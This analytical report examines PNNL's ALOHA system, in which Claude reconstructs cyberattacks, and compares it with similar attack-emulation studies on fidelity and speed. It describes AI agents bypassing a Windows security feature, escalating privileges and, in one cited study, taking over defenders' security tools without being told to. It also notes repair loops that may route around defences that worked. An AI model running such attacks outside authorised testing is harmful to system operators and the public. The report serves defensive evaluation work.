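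Newer models depend less on custom software. Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes an Anthropic update reporting that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks with only standard, open-source tools. The water plant test took place before Sonnet 4.5 came out, when custom software still made a large difference. PNNL could measure how much the scaffold contributes by giving Claude the same attack with and without it, but the lab has published no such comparison.

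### What PNNL has not published

PNNL has not released ALOHA's code or Claude's prompts. It has not listed the tools in the scaffold, so outsiders can't tell which kinds of attack the tools cover or how much of each step they do. Nor has it described the rules for handling errors, including when ALOHA should retry a step, replace it or stop and ask for help.

The missing results include how often a step works the first time and how often a repair rescues a failed one.

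Singer and colleagues initially held back Incalmo's code too, because they were still warning the companies whose models they had tested. But their paper quotes from the instructions they gave the models, describes the five tasks and reports results for each model on each network. Publishing similar details about ALOHA would let outsiders judge how well it works without giving them the tool.

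## The test on a model water treatment plant

PNNL's main evidence for ALOHA is a summer 2025 test on a model water treatment plant. The tool, running on Claude Sonnet 4, worked through more than 100 steps in three hours. The plant was a good place for the test because it had real industrial equipment and nobody depended on it for water. But the published accounts differ on what took three hours, and none of them includes what happened to the water.

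### The model plants

PNNL has built five model plants for CELR: a water treatment plant, a wastewater plant, a hydroelectric dam, a seaport and a freight rail yard. In Ocean News' *Keeping Our Seaports Cyber-Secure*, PNNL engineer Scott Warnick compares their size to that of a ping-pong table.

CISA uses the models to train people and test security products. Two national laboratories manage them, the second presumably being Idaho National Laboratory, since CISA has also held exercises at a CELR site in Idaho Falls, where energy companies and Louisiana State University practised against simulated attacks. PNNL (2024) lists two more partners, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and MITRE.

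The water treatment model has real pumps, valves, tanks and sensors, according to PNNL. Water runs from a reservoir through the treatment stages to a tank that represents a water tower. Two of the stages are imitations, with air in place of the ozone that a real plant would bubble through the water and LEDs in place of the ultraviolet lamps that would disinfect it.

Programmable logic controllers run the equipment. These small industrial computers read sensors and operate machinery, for example by stopping a pump when a tank is full. An attacker who took over a controller could keep the pump running until the tank overflowed. The model plant can show an overflow, badly mixed or filtered water, and operators losing track of what the plant is doing.

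According to PNNL's *Control Environment Laboratory Resource*, the laboratory also connects the industrial controls to a model of the owner's office network, so an attack can start on an office computer and reach a pump. The Idaho laboratory's models combine industrial controls with ordinary computers too, as Huddleston explained in *S9 Presentations* (2023).

CELR usually runs training exercises. The staff invent a company, give it an organisation chart and connect real computers in a network. Another group, such as the Johns Hopkins laboratory, scripts a sequence of attacks. A red team of people carries out the attacks, which is close to what ALOHA does, while the trainees, called the blue team, try to work out what is happening. If the red team gets far enough, it can change the water levels or make the disinfection lights flicker and go out. Tina Ellis, a PNNL security analyst who trained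 on the water plant, first saw the attack when a ransom demand appeared on the computer screens.

### Why not use a real plant

A company can test an attack on a copy of its office network, or sometimes on the original at a quiet hour, but water plants have to run all the time. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack may disrupt them. Many operators also lack the staff and money to recover from a test that goes wrong.

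The US Department of War warns in its guidance that standard office security methods can be ineffective and even dangerous on industrial systems, because these systems have old equipment, use unusual communication protocols and prioritize availability.

ALOHA's automatic repairs would add to this risk, because an operator couldn't know in advance every command the plant would receive. On a model plant, a bad command might spill some water in the laboratory.

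The attack was a rehearsal, but much of the equipment was real. With real controllers and pumps, testers can see whether a malicious command moves anything and what the equipment does next. A simulation that exists only in software would be safer still, and detailed ones are useful, but it can show only the effects that its programmers thought to include. The published accounts blur the distinction between the two kinds of test. Anthropic calls the plant both a "high-fidelity simulation" and a "cyber-physical model", and PNNL calls the exercise a "simulated test".

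The model's disinfection lights are LEDs that don't disinfect anything, so it can show that an attacker switched them off but not how unsafe the water would become. PNNL checked its models with industry partners, which makes them more credible as examples of typical plants, but an attack that works on a typical plant may fail at many of the more than 153,000 public drinking water systems in the United States.

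### What took three hours

The three published accounts attach the same figure to different jobs.

| Account | What took three hours | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| PNNL | Defending against a complex attack of more than 100 steps | Weeks to reconstruct such an attack |
| Anthropic | Reconstructing the attack | Multiple weeks |
| SIGNAL Media | Completing attack sequences of more than 100 steps | Weeks to replicate an attack |

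At the library, reconstructing the attack would mean building a working copy of the stranger's four steps. Completing the sequence could mean just running the finished copy. Defending against the attack would mean changing something, such as the front-desk password, and running the copy again to check that it failed.

The evidence suggests that the three hours cover reconstructing the attack. PNNL compares them with the weeks that reconstruction usually takes, which is fair only if both figures cover the same work. Anthropic attributes its figure to PNNL and had data from the two researchers who led the project. An animation in PNNL's release also shows reconstruction as the stage that ALOHA shortens, with testing and updating defences coming after it.

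PNNL says the researchers used ALOHA to "bolster the defenses" of the plant, so they may have gone on to those later stages. But it doesn't describe any protection they added, or a second attack that failed because of it, so the claim of "defense in hours" goes further than the test it describes.

SIGNAL Media's version probably paraphrases PNNL's, since the article cites the release in its next sentence. It may also be compatible with Anthropic's. ALOHA builds an attack partly by running steps and repairing the ones that fail, so it could have finished reconstructing the attack when it first completed the sequence.

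The timing also seems to fit building an attack better than replaying a finished one. Three hours for 100 steps is an average of 108 seconds per step. Truong says in the release that one small action might take ALOHA a millisecond, so 100 such actions would take a tenth of a second. Some steps, such as copying many files, are much slower, but most of the three hours was probably spent working out commands, waiting for results and trying again.

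It is also unclear how many attacks the three-hour figure covers. PNNL refers to one complex attack, while Anthropic and SIGNAL Media refer to attacks, in the plural, which may mean several runs of the same one. If ALOHA rebuilt several different attacks in three hours, that would be a stronger result than the one PNNL describes.

### When a prepared tool failed

According to Anthropic, PNNL's team had prepared a tool to bypass a Windows security feature during the test. After receiving a report that the tool had failed, Claude found another way to bypass the feature.

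Truong's account in SIGNAL Media differs slightly. Truong blamed the network fault that kept ALOHA from downloading a prepared file, and said the attack was meant to give an ordinary user privileged access to a computer.

The two accounts could describe the same event. SIGNAL Media presents Truong's account as an explanation of the episode Anthropic described, and if the tool depended on the file, a broken connection would have made it fail. But Anthropic attributes the failure to the tool's mechanism, which didn't always work, and doesn't mention the network. Truong may have been remembering another run.

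Anthropic also praises Claude's "notable resourcefulness", while Truong mentions ALOHA's automatic retry feature. Both probably played a part.

Claude recognised that something had failed and chose a substitute without being told which one to use. It didn't invent a new kind of attack in either version. Recovering from a failure this way is a modest ability, but a long attack depends on it. Suppose each of 100 steps works 99% of the time and one failure stops the attack. Only about 37% of runs would finish (0.99^100). If ALOHA could retry each failed step once with the same chance of success, about 99% would finish. These percentages are invented, and real failures often have a common cause that a second attempt won't fix. A different method is more likely to help in those cases, so Claude's substitution was more useful than a simple retry would have been.

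The substitution surprised the people running the test and may have made the copy less faithful to the original attack. Truong said ALOHA had done "something outside of what we originally planned" and saw this as a strength. It did no harm on a model plant, but the operator of a real plant would probably not welcome a similar surprise.

### What PNNL has not reported about the test

Truong's remark about an ordinary user gaining privileges is the most specific public description of the attack. Attackers do this in many intrusions, so the remark doesn't identify the original attack. Because PNNL hasn't named the attack or said whether it came from a real incident, outsiders can't compare the reconstruction with its source.

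It is also unclear whether the attack reached the industrial equipment. The published accounts give technical details only about Windows computers and a network connection, and none mentions a controller, pump or valve. The attack may have disrupted the treatment process, but an attack of 100 steps could also take place entirely on the office network attached to the model. In that case, the test would show that ALOHA can rebuild a long attack on ordinary computers, but would reveal little about industrial ones. PNNL could readily say which happened, because it built the model to make physical damage easy to see.

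SIGNAL Media uses the word "completed", which suggests that the attack reached its end, but it doesn't report how many steps succeeded and how many ALOHA skipped. It also doesn't give the number of runs, so three hours could be the average time, the best time or the time of the only successful run.

At least one protection was switched on, since Claude had to get past a Windows security feature. It is unknown whether the computers also had antivirus software, and if they did, the team may have set it to ignore Caldera's programs. No account mentions a blue team trying to stop the attack. Defenders who noticed the first attempt to gain privileges might have disconnected the computer before Claude tried again.

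Neither PNNL nor Anthropic reports that a human team did the same job. PNNL describes what "typically" happens, and Anthropic calls the time saved an estimate, so the figure of several weeks probably comes from general experience. A direct comparison would have been practical, because CELR already brings in human red teams to attack its models from a script, and one of them could have started from the same written description as ALOHA.

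### What newer models have done

Sonnet 4 is long out of date, and newer models have produced more striking results on industrial equipment. In October 2026 the US consulting firm Booz Allen reported tests of leading AI models in an isolated industrial laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) says the models met every objective in eight scenarios. (OT is operational technology, the computers and machinery that run a physical process.) The models found their way around unfamiliar systems, changed their approach when blocked and moved physical equipment within minutes.

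The headline figure of just over 16 minutes has a problem much like that of PNNL's three hours. In Townsend's account, the models took that long to get from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial control network. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) applies the figure to manipulating the equipment as well. Townsend's version is probably safer to use because it is more precise about the start and end points.

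Booz Allen has a commercial interest in alarming results. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 industrial security assessments and three industrial security laboratories. A month before the October tests, Booz Allen (2026) released a report on AI attackers alongside a new product for defending against them. The report covered 18 American and Chinese models and found that a leading one could break into a network and take full control of it without human guidance. The firm's laboratories and experience also make it well placed to run such tests, so its results deserve attention, but they need confirmation from someone without a commercial interest in them.

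*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult cyber range (a practice network for attacks) that the UK government's AI Security Institute had built. This makes rapid progress since Sonnet 4 hard to doubt, although success on a practice network doesn't by itself show that a model can control a water plant.

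Progress has also been uneven. Sabin describes research in which the security company Frenos tested ten unnamed models on planning attacks against industrial systems. Three of them produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered among the most capable succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The models made 2,520 attempts at complete plans, so luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Frenos used fairly simple software around the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thought better software could have raised the scores. Frenos tested only planning, whereas ALOHA has to get an attack to run.

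Booz Allen's 16 minutes and PNNL's three hours measure different things, so they don't show that AI became 11 times faster in just over a year. Booz Allen's models had objectives to reach and could presumably take any route that worked, whereas ALOHA had to rebuild a particular attack, including steps that a quicker attacker might have skipped. The 16 minutes cover reaching the control network, while the three hours probably cover the construction of a whole attack. The laboratories were also different, and a model can get through a poorly protected network faster.

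PNNL is well placed to compare a current version of Claude with the earlier one. It designed CELR's computer networks so that staff could restore them to the same state, and it still has the description of the 2025 attack. If ALOHA rebuilt that attack on the same model plant with a current version of Claude, any change in the time taken or the number of failed steps would be mostly due to the new version. PNNL has not published such a test.

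## Whether the copy matches the original attack

PNNL has published no figures on how closely ALOHA's copies match the original attacks. Its description of a complex attack is also hard to check. PNNL says such an attack might include 20 different tactics, but ATT&CK has only 15, according to Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues, so PNNL may be counting something else. The most relevant of the similar systems that other teams have measured left out about half of the techniques in the reports it worked from, even though most of its steps ran.

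### Precision, recall and execution success

The published studies measure fidelity by comparing the ATT&CK techniques in the attack report with those in the copy. Precision is the share of the copy's techniques that also appear in the report, and recall is the share of the report's techniques that also appear in the copy.

A July 2026 paper, *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence*, gives a useful example. Its authors, most of them at Chonnam National University in South Korea, looked closely at one copy that their system had made. It shared 19 techniques with the report. Another 2 techniques appeared only in the copy, and 35 appeared only in the report. The copy therefore had 21 techniques and the report had 54:

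- Precision = 19 / 21, or about 90%
- Recall = 19 / 54, or about 35%

Almost everything in the copy was also in the original attack, but 35 of the original techniques, nearly two thirds, were missing. The team says the copy preserved the core of the attack. However, a defender who used it to test a network would learn little about the missing techniques.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number by taking their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 51% here. An ordinary average would be 63%, but the harmonic mean stays low if either measure is low. A copy containing a single correct technique and nothing else would have 100% precision but an F1 under 4%.

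Execution success is the share of the copy's steps that run without failing. It doesn't measure whether the copy matches the original attack, because every step can run even if the copy reproduces the wrong attack.

All these measures miss some differences that matter to a defender. Precision and recall compare techniques, so a copy that uses the right technique in a different way from the attacker still gets a full score. They also ignore the order of the steps and depend on labels that the model gives to its own steps. In the Chonnam tests, about 5% of the labels from the best-performing model didn't exist in ATT&CK.

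Labels can also make a copy look less complete than it is. When the Chonnam team examined the missing techniques, it found that the model had sometimes merged two techniques into one step and labelled only one of them. In the library attack, a single step might find the staff calendar and copy it. If the model labelled that step only as copying, recall would fall even though nothing was missing.

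### The Chonnam study

The Chonnam team tested its system on 11 reports that the Korea Internet & Security Agency published between 2020 and 2024. Each describes a real intrusion and follows ATT&CK's structure, and the average length is about 41 pages. The reports also include details such as log extracts, file locations and the attackers' commands, so they are unusually good material for reconstruction.

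The system resembles ALOHA as far as outsiders can tell. A language model reads the report and lists the attacker's goals, then turns them into steps for a particular test network, using a human-written description of that network. Caldera runs the steps. When one fails, the system sorts the failure into one of four types, such as a badly written command or a missing file, and asks the model for a correction, up to three times.

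The team tried four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast, and ran each one five times on every report, making 220 runs in all. Claude had the best F1. Its copies had 27 steps on average, with the following results:

| Measure | Average | Range across the 11 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 74% | 54% to 95% |
| Recall | 52% | 37% to 70% |
| F1 | 61% | 46% to 77% |
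| Execution success at first | 70% | 53% to 86% |
| Execution success after repair | 84% | 69% to 96% |

A copy can run well without closely matching the report. The report in the example above had the highest execution success, 96%, but its copies had an average recall of only 42%. Another report's copies ran 92% of their steps, but only 54% of their techniques came from the report.

A system can raise its execution success rate by attempting fewer steps. Gemini had the highest rate after repair, at 88%, but its copies were about half as long as Claude's and its F1 was the lowest of the four, at 43%. If PNNL reports only the share of ALOHA's steps that ran, readers will learn little about how closely its copies match the original attacks.

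Repair raised execution success by between 15 and 17 percentage points for all four models. Claude's averages imply that repair fixed nearly half of the failed steps, while the paper's breakdown by type of failure counts 156 out of 476, or about a third. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but by either count, most of the steps that failed at first never ran.

No published figure gives the share of a report's techniques that both appear in Claude's copy and run. If failures were spread evenly, it would be about 44% (52% × 84%). The true share could be higher or lower, because the techniques that are hardest to copy may also be the most likely to fail, or the model may have left those out from the start.

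The models are from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better. But one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is newer than the version of Claude in ALOHA's water plant test, and there is no obvious reason to assume that ALOHA's copies were more complete than theirs. PNNL's software may have made up for the older model, or its attack report may have been easier to follow, but PNNL has published nothing that would settle this.

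### What counts as a step that ran

The Chonnam team switched off security software on the test network, including Microsoft's antivirus program, to measure only the quality of the copies. The three computers passed about 91% of the checks in a Korean government security guide, but two had no active firewall and the third had no antivirus software. The steps that ran therefore did not have to get past the defences a company would normally have.

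This was reasonable for the team's purpose, because if antivirus software had blocked a step, they would have had trouble telling whether the copy was wrong or the defence had worked. But it means the 84% doesn't measure how often the same steps would work on a protected network, where some would probably fail.

A step may also have run without performing the action in its label. The team's instructions let the model write a harmless stand-in when it couldn't carry out the real step. At the library, a stand-in might display "calendar copied" without copying anything. Because it would run without an error, it would count towards execution success. The paper doesn't report how many successful steps were stand-ins.

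The team reports that the copies of all 11 attacks reached the attacker's final goal, which in most cases was to send data out of the network. This suggests that the copies worked as complete attacks. But the team checked this by looking for a suitable step that had run successfully, so the result has the same weaknesses as the execution figures.

### Working from shorter reports

The fidelity scores were much lower when the Chonnam team used reports from an earlier system, AURORA, which builds attacks differently. *From Sands to Mansions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how AURORA draws on a library of 5,555 ready-made actions from five public tools. A language model has labelled each action with what it needs before it can run and what it changes. Conventional planning software then links the actions into an attack, much as Bounty Hunter does.

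AURORA uses the attack report to choose between possible actions. A language model lists the techniques in the report, and an action earns a reward only if its technique is on the list. The size of the reward depends on how closely the action's description resembles the one in the report, and the planner prefers attacks with a higher total. AURORA can use only actions already in its library, but these come from established tools, so they are more likely to work than something a model has just written.

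Parts of the original attack can be lost at the reading stage. Wang and colleagues report that the model found an average of 69% of the techniques in a set of US government reports. When a sentence described two techniques, the model sometimes found only one.

The Chonnam team compared the two systems on ten of these reports, most of them about ransomware, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its own.

| Measure | AURORA | Chonnam system |
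|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps | 25 | 29 |
| Execution success at first | 61% | 33% |
| Execution success after repair | No repair | 65% |
| Precision | 28% | 27% |
| Recall | 24% | 35% |
| F1 | 26% | 31% |

The Chonnam team concludes that its system did better overall, but the lead is small. After repair, its system had the higher execution success on five reports and AURORA on four, with one tie. The comparison may also have been unfair to AURORA. The Chonnam paper says AURORA moves on when a step fails, but Wang and colleagues say it removes the failed action and plans that stage again. AURORA may have been unable to replan in this test because the Chonnam team used finished attacks that AURORA's developers had released.

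The drop from the Korean reports is more striking, since 70% of the steps Claude wrote from those ran at first, compared with 33% here. The Chonnam team thinks the main reason is that AURORA's reports are shorter and less detailed, so the model had less to work from when it wrote the commands. AURORA's reports average about 5,600 words, and the Korean ones about 30,800.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The reports came from different publishers, and the test networks were different. The 5,600-word figure is an average for all 250 of AURORA's reports, and the ten in this test may have been longer or shorter. A better test would be to cut the Korean reports to a few pages and run them again on the same network.

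Repair made up for enough of the missing detail to nearly double the share of steps that ran, to about two thirds. But it couldn't supply facts about the original attack that the report had left out, and only about a quarter of the techniques in the copies came from the reports. A defender watching such a copy run could easily mistake it for an accurate one.

Low precision can come from gaps in the report rather than mistakes by the model. If a report leaves out the first break-in, a working copy needs a plausible substitute, and that added step lowers its precision even though the attacker must have got in somehow.

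*The Procedural Semantics Gap in Structured CTI* (2025) raises a similar concern about the machine-readable version of ATT&CK. (CTI is cyber threat intelligence, or information about attackers and their methods.) Organisations widely use the ATT&CK data to describe threats, but researchers have hardly studied whether it is suitable for reproducing attacks directly.

A description of a sentence or two may be enough for ALOHA to produce an attack that runs, as PNNL's phrase "simple plain-language text guidance" suggests. It is unlikely to be enough to reproduce a particular attack, because the model has to make up most of the detail.

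### How much of a match is coincidence

Most attackers need to do some of the same things, such as finding other computers on the network, so any two long attacks will have techniques in common. To measure this overlap, Wang and colleagues had AURORA build two attacks for each of 50 reports, one with guidance from the report and one without. The guided attacks contained an average of 17 techniques from the report, compared with 13 for the unguided ones.

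AURORA's count was 17 matches with the report and 13 without it, so about three quarters of the matches would probably have been there anyway. A statistical test suggests that the improvement from guidance wasn't luck. The Chonnam paper gives no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of its 74% precision came from reading the reports.

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they asked AI agents to imitate particular hacking groups. (APT stands for advanced persistent threat, a term for skilled and usually state-backed attackers.) They gave Claude Opus 4.6 descriptions of five groups, three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean. Each imitation attacked two practice networks, one office and one military, while another AI agent defended them. They ran each attack against two defender models, for 20 experiments in total.

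The attackers broke into several computers in all ten office experiments. In the military experiments, they made almost no progress because of barriers between parts of the network. The team compared the techniques in the office attacks with ATT&CK's profiles of the real groups. Precision ranged from 55% for the imitation of North Korea's Lazarus Group to 80% for that of the Russian group APT29.

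These figures are less impressive than they look, because a group's profile collects techniques from many attacks over many years and is therefore much easier to match than a report on one attack. Individual experiments used only 4% to 34% of the profile techniques that the networks could have supported. The imitations also left out some of the groups' most distinctive behaviour, including custom malware and efforts to remove traces of an attack.

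All 20 experiments began in the same way, whichever group the agent was supposed to imitate. In eight of the ten office experiments, the agent took over one of the defenders' security tools, although no group's profile included that instruction. The groups became easier to tell apart only in the later stages of successful attacks. The team attributes the early similarity to the shared model and tools, and describes the early behaviour as "too generic" for a defender to tell which group was being imitated.

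The paper concludes that the imitations were good enough to be mistaken for the real groups, but also that they bore little resemblance to them. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, and the second seems better supported for the early stages. Supporting the first would require comparing each imitation with the other four groups' profiles as well. If the imitation of APT29 also matched 70% of the techniques in another group's profile, its 80% match with APT29's own profile would be weak evidence that it could be mistaken for APT29.

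Balassone and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the subject. The four lead authors all work at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that supplies the agent software in the study and one of the two defending models, yet the paper declares no competing interests. A language model drafted each experiment's results from the logs, and a person then checked the draft. The findings may still be right, and the evidence of shared habits does little to promote the product. But the precision figures need confirmation from a team that doesn't sell such agents.

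ALOHA starts from a specific attack, so the model's default patterns should affect the result less than they would if it started from a group's general profile. PNNL could check this by giving ALOHA two very different attack reports and comparing the reconstructions. If the reconstructions resembled each other more than the reports did, the model would be adding patterns of its own.

### Copying the attack or adapting it

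An agent that changes its methods can complete an attack that would otherwise have stopped, but the attack may then no longer test the defences against the original. This happened on a small scale in the water plant run that Anthropic describes, when Claude replaced a method that had failed. After that, the run tested the plant's defences only against the new method.

The argument for strict copying is that it shows clearly whether a new rule stops the original attack. If the library blocks the front-desk account from copying files but the agent gets the calendar another way, the attack still succeeds, and the library may wrongly conclude that its rule is useless.

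Substitution can start before an attack runs. When a report names a tool that AURORA doesn't have, AURORA picks a close alternative and rearranges the later steps to suit. The attack keeps its logic, but a defence that detects the original tool might miss the replacement.

There is also a good case for letting the copy adapt. Real attackers don't give up when one method fails, so a network that stops only the exact original attack isn't very safe. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues argue that an emulated attacker must be able to plan as it goes, because it can learn some facts about a network only during the attack. A strict copy may also stop too early. For example, a network fault at the second of 100 steps would leave the other 98 untested.

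Training is another reason to vary an attack, since staff may otherwise learn to spot only one version. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues therefore want emulation tools to be able to vary the attack route for exercises and repeat it exactly when comparing defences. They also want testers to be able to limit the tools to techniques from a real campaign.

PNNL presents ALOHA as a way to find out whether new protections stop a known attack. That test requires a faithful copy, so reproducing the original attack should come first. After that test, defenders can let the agent adapt and see how far it gets.

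An agent also has to distinguish laboratory faults, such as a broken network connection, from defences that block a step. Working around a fault may be harmless, but a blocked step is the result the testers were looking for. The two can produce similar error messages. The Chonnam system, for example, treats a refusal of access as a fault to repair. This made sense with security software switched off, but on a protected network the system might try to bypass a defence that had just worked.

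### What a log of substitutions would add

ALOHA already records the tools it uses and the commands it runs. It would be more useful if it also recorded where the copy departed from the attack report, and why. For the library attack, such a log might look like this:

| Step in the report | Step in the copy | Reason for the change | What the test shows about the original step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the password off a sticky note | Use a password from the testers | The test computer had no sticky note | Nothing |
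| Look through the shared folders | Same as in the report | No change | Whether anyone noticed |
| Copy the staff calendar | Take a screenshot of it | A new rule blocked copying | The rule worked |

The librarian could see from the log that the new rule had stopped the original attack, that screenshots were the next problem to solve, and that the test had left out the first step. Without the log, the library would know only that the attack had succeeded.

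A log like this would be even more valuable for an attack of 100 steps. Suppose ALOHA completed such an attack after replacing ten steps, six because of faults in the test network and four because a defence had blocked them. Its execution success would be 100%. But the defences would have stopped the original attack at four steps, and nobody would know whether they could have stopped it at the other six. Using the log, testers could fix the six faults and run those steps again as the report describes them.

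PNNL could also use the log to calculate precision and recall twice, once for the attack ALOHA planned and once for the attack it carried out. The difference would show how much the repairs had reduced fidelity. PNNL could publish these numbers without naming any techniques.

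## How much time the tool saves

PNNL makes two different claims about speed in its January news release. It says at the start that generative AI performs complex operations "in minutes instead of weeks", and later describes the test on the model water plant under the heading "Defense in hours, not weeks". Only the claim about hours is supported by a published test.

### What each figure times

The published figures cover jobs of very different sizes. The table's last column is a rough calculation that assumes eight-hour days and 40-hour weeks, and counts "multiple weeks" as at least two and "several minutes" as at least three.

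| Job | ALOHA's time | Time by hand | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified "complex operations" | Minutes | Weeks | Too vague to calculate |
| Building the attacks in the Conti playbook | About an hour | 20 to 30 days | 160 to 240 times |
| The plant test, with more than 100 steps | Three hours | Multiple weeks | At least 27 times |
| One small action | A millisecond | Several minutes | At least 180,000 times |

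The millisecond figure can't be applied to a whole attack, because it probably includes only the time needed to run a finished command and excludes the time Claude takes to write it.

The Conti figures are the closest available comparison between ALOHA and a person, but nobody timed the two side by side. Willis was recalling a job from a few years earlier when he told SIGNAL Media it took 20 to 30 days. That time included making sure the attacks worked, and it isn't clear whether ALOHA's hour did too.

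### Where the weeks come from

ALOHA averaged about 1.8 minutes a step in the plant test. A person who needed five minutes for each of the 100 steps would finish in just over eight hours, not weeks, and ALOHA would be less than three times as fast.

A person would have to spend an average of 48 minutes on each of the 100 steps to fill even two working weeks. Entering a command is much quicker than that, so most of the time must go on interpreting the attack report, writing the commands, finding out why they fail and building an environment to run them in. PNNL similarly describes programmers sifting through hundreds of tools to reconstruct both the attack and "the overall attack environment".

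The model plant, Claude's tools and at least one attack file already existed when the test began. If the weeks given for manual reconstruction include such preparation and ALOHA's three hours don't, the comparison overstates the time ALOHA saves. For example, if a manual reconstruction took three working weeks and one of them was spent on the test environment, ALOHA's time should be compared with the other two, and the speed-up would fall from 40 times to 27.

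That would still be a large saving, but checking the result could reduce it much more. Someone has to compare ALOHA's version of the attack with the report afterwards, which a specialist building it by hand does along the way. At ten minutes a step, checking 100 steps would take nearly 17 hours, bringing the whole job to about 20 hours, or roughly a quarter of two working weeks.

### Outside estimates of the manual work

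Truong told SIGNAL Media that reproducing a common kind of ransomware attack could take a team of experts "a few weeks to months". Axios refers to weeks of manual scripting but gives no source. Anthropic quotes PNNL's own estimate of multiple weeks. Without a timed reconstruction by people, PNNL's estimate can only be checked against outside figures.

The most useful figure comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, which estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, or about 38 minutes a step. At that rate, 100 steps would take 62.5 hours, or nearly eight working days.

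AISI's figure is also an estimate, and it is for a different job. Its hypothetical attacker has to find a route through the network, while someone rebuilding an attack can follow the report. But the attacker can take any route that works and doesn't have to build the network first. The estimate suggests that a week or two is reasonable for an attack of 100 steps, even without building a test environment, but it gives less support to a baseline of months.

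MITRE's Wizard Spider emulation was a much larger job, because it served as a public test of security products. Damodaran and Rowe's figures for it add up to 66 person-months, assuming everyone worked full-time. The three tasks closest to ALOHA's work account for 36 of these.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a published comparison that includes people's times for a smaller task, compares five language models with human experts at drawing attack graphs, which are diagrams of the routes an attacker could take through a system. The experts needed 30 to 90 minutes for each of five exercises, and the models were 60 to 245 times as fast. Drawing a graph is a bit like planning an attack, but the graph doesn't have to run on a real machine, so the comparison leaves out the debugging that probably takes up much of a manual reconstruction.

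Estimates of the price are weaker. Every account that gives one says "tens of thousands of dollars", but PNNL applies the figure to rebuilding a sophisticated attack and its environment, while IT Brew applies it to professional penetration tests and full simulations by red-team services, which may include planning, advice and a final report. Neither gives a price list or an example of a bill. MITRE's *Micro Emulation Plans* also describes long emulation plans as costly, again without figures, and proposes shorter, fully automated plans as a remedy.

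PNNL's price is at least plausible. *Cybersecurity AI* values its experts' time at $45 an hour, which it calls conservative. Three people working for four weeks at that rate would cost $21,600, and a consulting firm would probably charge more. One person working for two weeks would cost only $3,600, so PNNL seems to have based its price on a team, a longer job or a much higher rate.

The baseline may also be out of date. PNNL compares ALOHA with people using older tools, but a specialist can now ask an ordinary AI assistant to write commands and explain errors. Willis said that every team in the 2025 DEF CON finals had used AI to help with its attacks. A specialist with an assistant would probably finish sooner than the people in PNNL's comparison, so ALOHA would save less time.

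### The timings from Chonnam

*Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence*, the study from Chonnam National University, has the best published timings for a similar system. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, its system took an average of 23 minutes in total: 3.3 minutes to write an attack and repair failed steps, 17 minutes to run the steps, and 3 minutes for what the paper lists as preparation. The averages for individual reports ranged from 13 to 38 minutes.

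These attacks had about 27 steps, so the system needed 51 seconds per step. At that rate, an attack of 100 steps would take about 85 minutes. ALOHA's three hours are therefore believable, and even a little slow, although the two teams may count steps differently. The Chonnam copies also left out about half of the techniques in the reports, and more complete copies would have taken longer.

Running the steps took nearly three quarters of the time, averaging 37 seconds per step. A model that wrote and repaired the attacks instantly would have cut the total only from 23 minutes to 20. Newer models may save similarly little time once a system spends most of its time waiting for the test machines.

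The 23 minutes don't include the manual preparation. The Chonnam team set up the test network, described it for the model, and added whatever each report required, such as a web server or shared folders. The paper doesn't report how long this took and leaves automating it to future work. For a company without a test network, this preparation could easily take longer than everything the system does.

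Using Claude cost an average of $0.35 per report, for about 52,000 input tokens and 13,000 output tokens. At the same prices and ratio of input to output, ALOHA's million-token test would have cost about $27. The actual cost could be several times higher, because an agent may process its instructions and earlier results again before each new action, but it would still be far less than tens of thousands of dollars. Staff time, the test network and software development would account for most of the cost.

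The study's comparison with manual work is much less useful than its timings. It counts 14 attack scenarios released in MITRE's public evaluation library between 2019 and 2025, and divides the period by that number to get about 5.1 months per scenario. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument, treating a slightly different count of 17 attack chains in eight years as evidence of immense manual effort.

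Both calculations measure how often MITRE published scenarios, not how long each one took to build. MITRE might have built each scenario in less time than the gap between releases, or it might have taken longer and worked on several at once.

The supposed average of 5.1 months per scenario can be misleading. By MITRE's own figures, the tasks in the Wizard Spider emulation, which was part of the same evaluation programme, add up to 17 months, more than three times as long. Some tasks may have overlapped, and several people worked on each, so the publication dates aren't enough to work out either the calendar time or the labour. It would therefore be meaningless to divide 5.1 months by 3.3 minutes and conclude that the Chonnam system is almost 70,000 times as fast as a person.

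The Chonnam team used publication dates because none of the eight earlier studies it checked reported how long it takes to write an attack plan by hand. Damodaran and Rowe's account, which isn't among the eight, would have been a better but still imperfect baseline.

### Faster reconstruction in a longer process

Reconstructing the attack is only one stage between receiving a report and updating the defences, so how much sooner the defences improve depends on how long the other stages take.

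The following hypothetical example assumes that a company needs 40 eight-hour working days to get from a report to repaired defences.

| Stage | By hand | With ALOHA |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report and plan the test | 5 days | 5 days |
| Reconstruct the attack | 15 days | 3 hours |
| Test the defences | 5 days | 5 days |
| Choose, approve and install the repairs | 15 days | 15 days |
| Total | 40 days | About 25.4 days |

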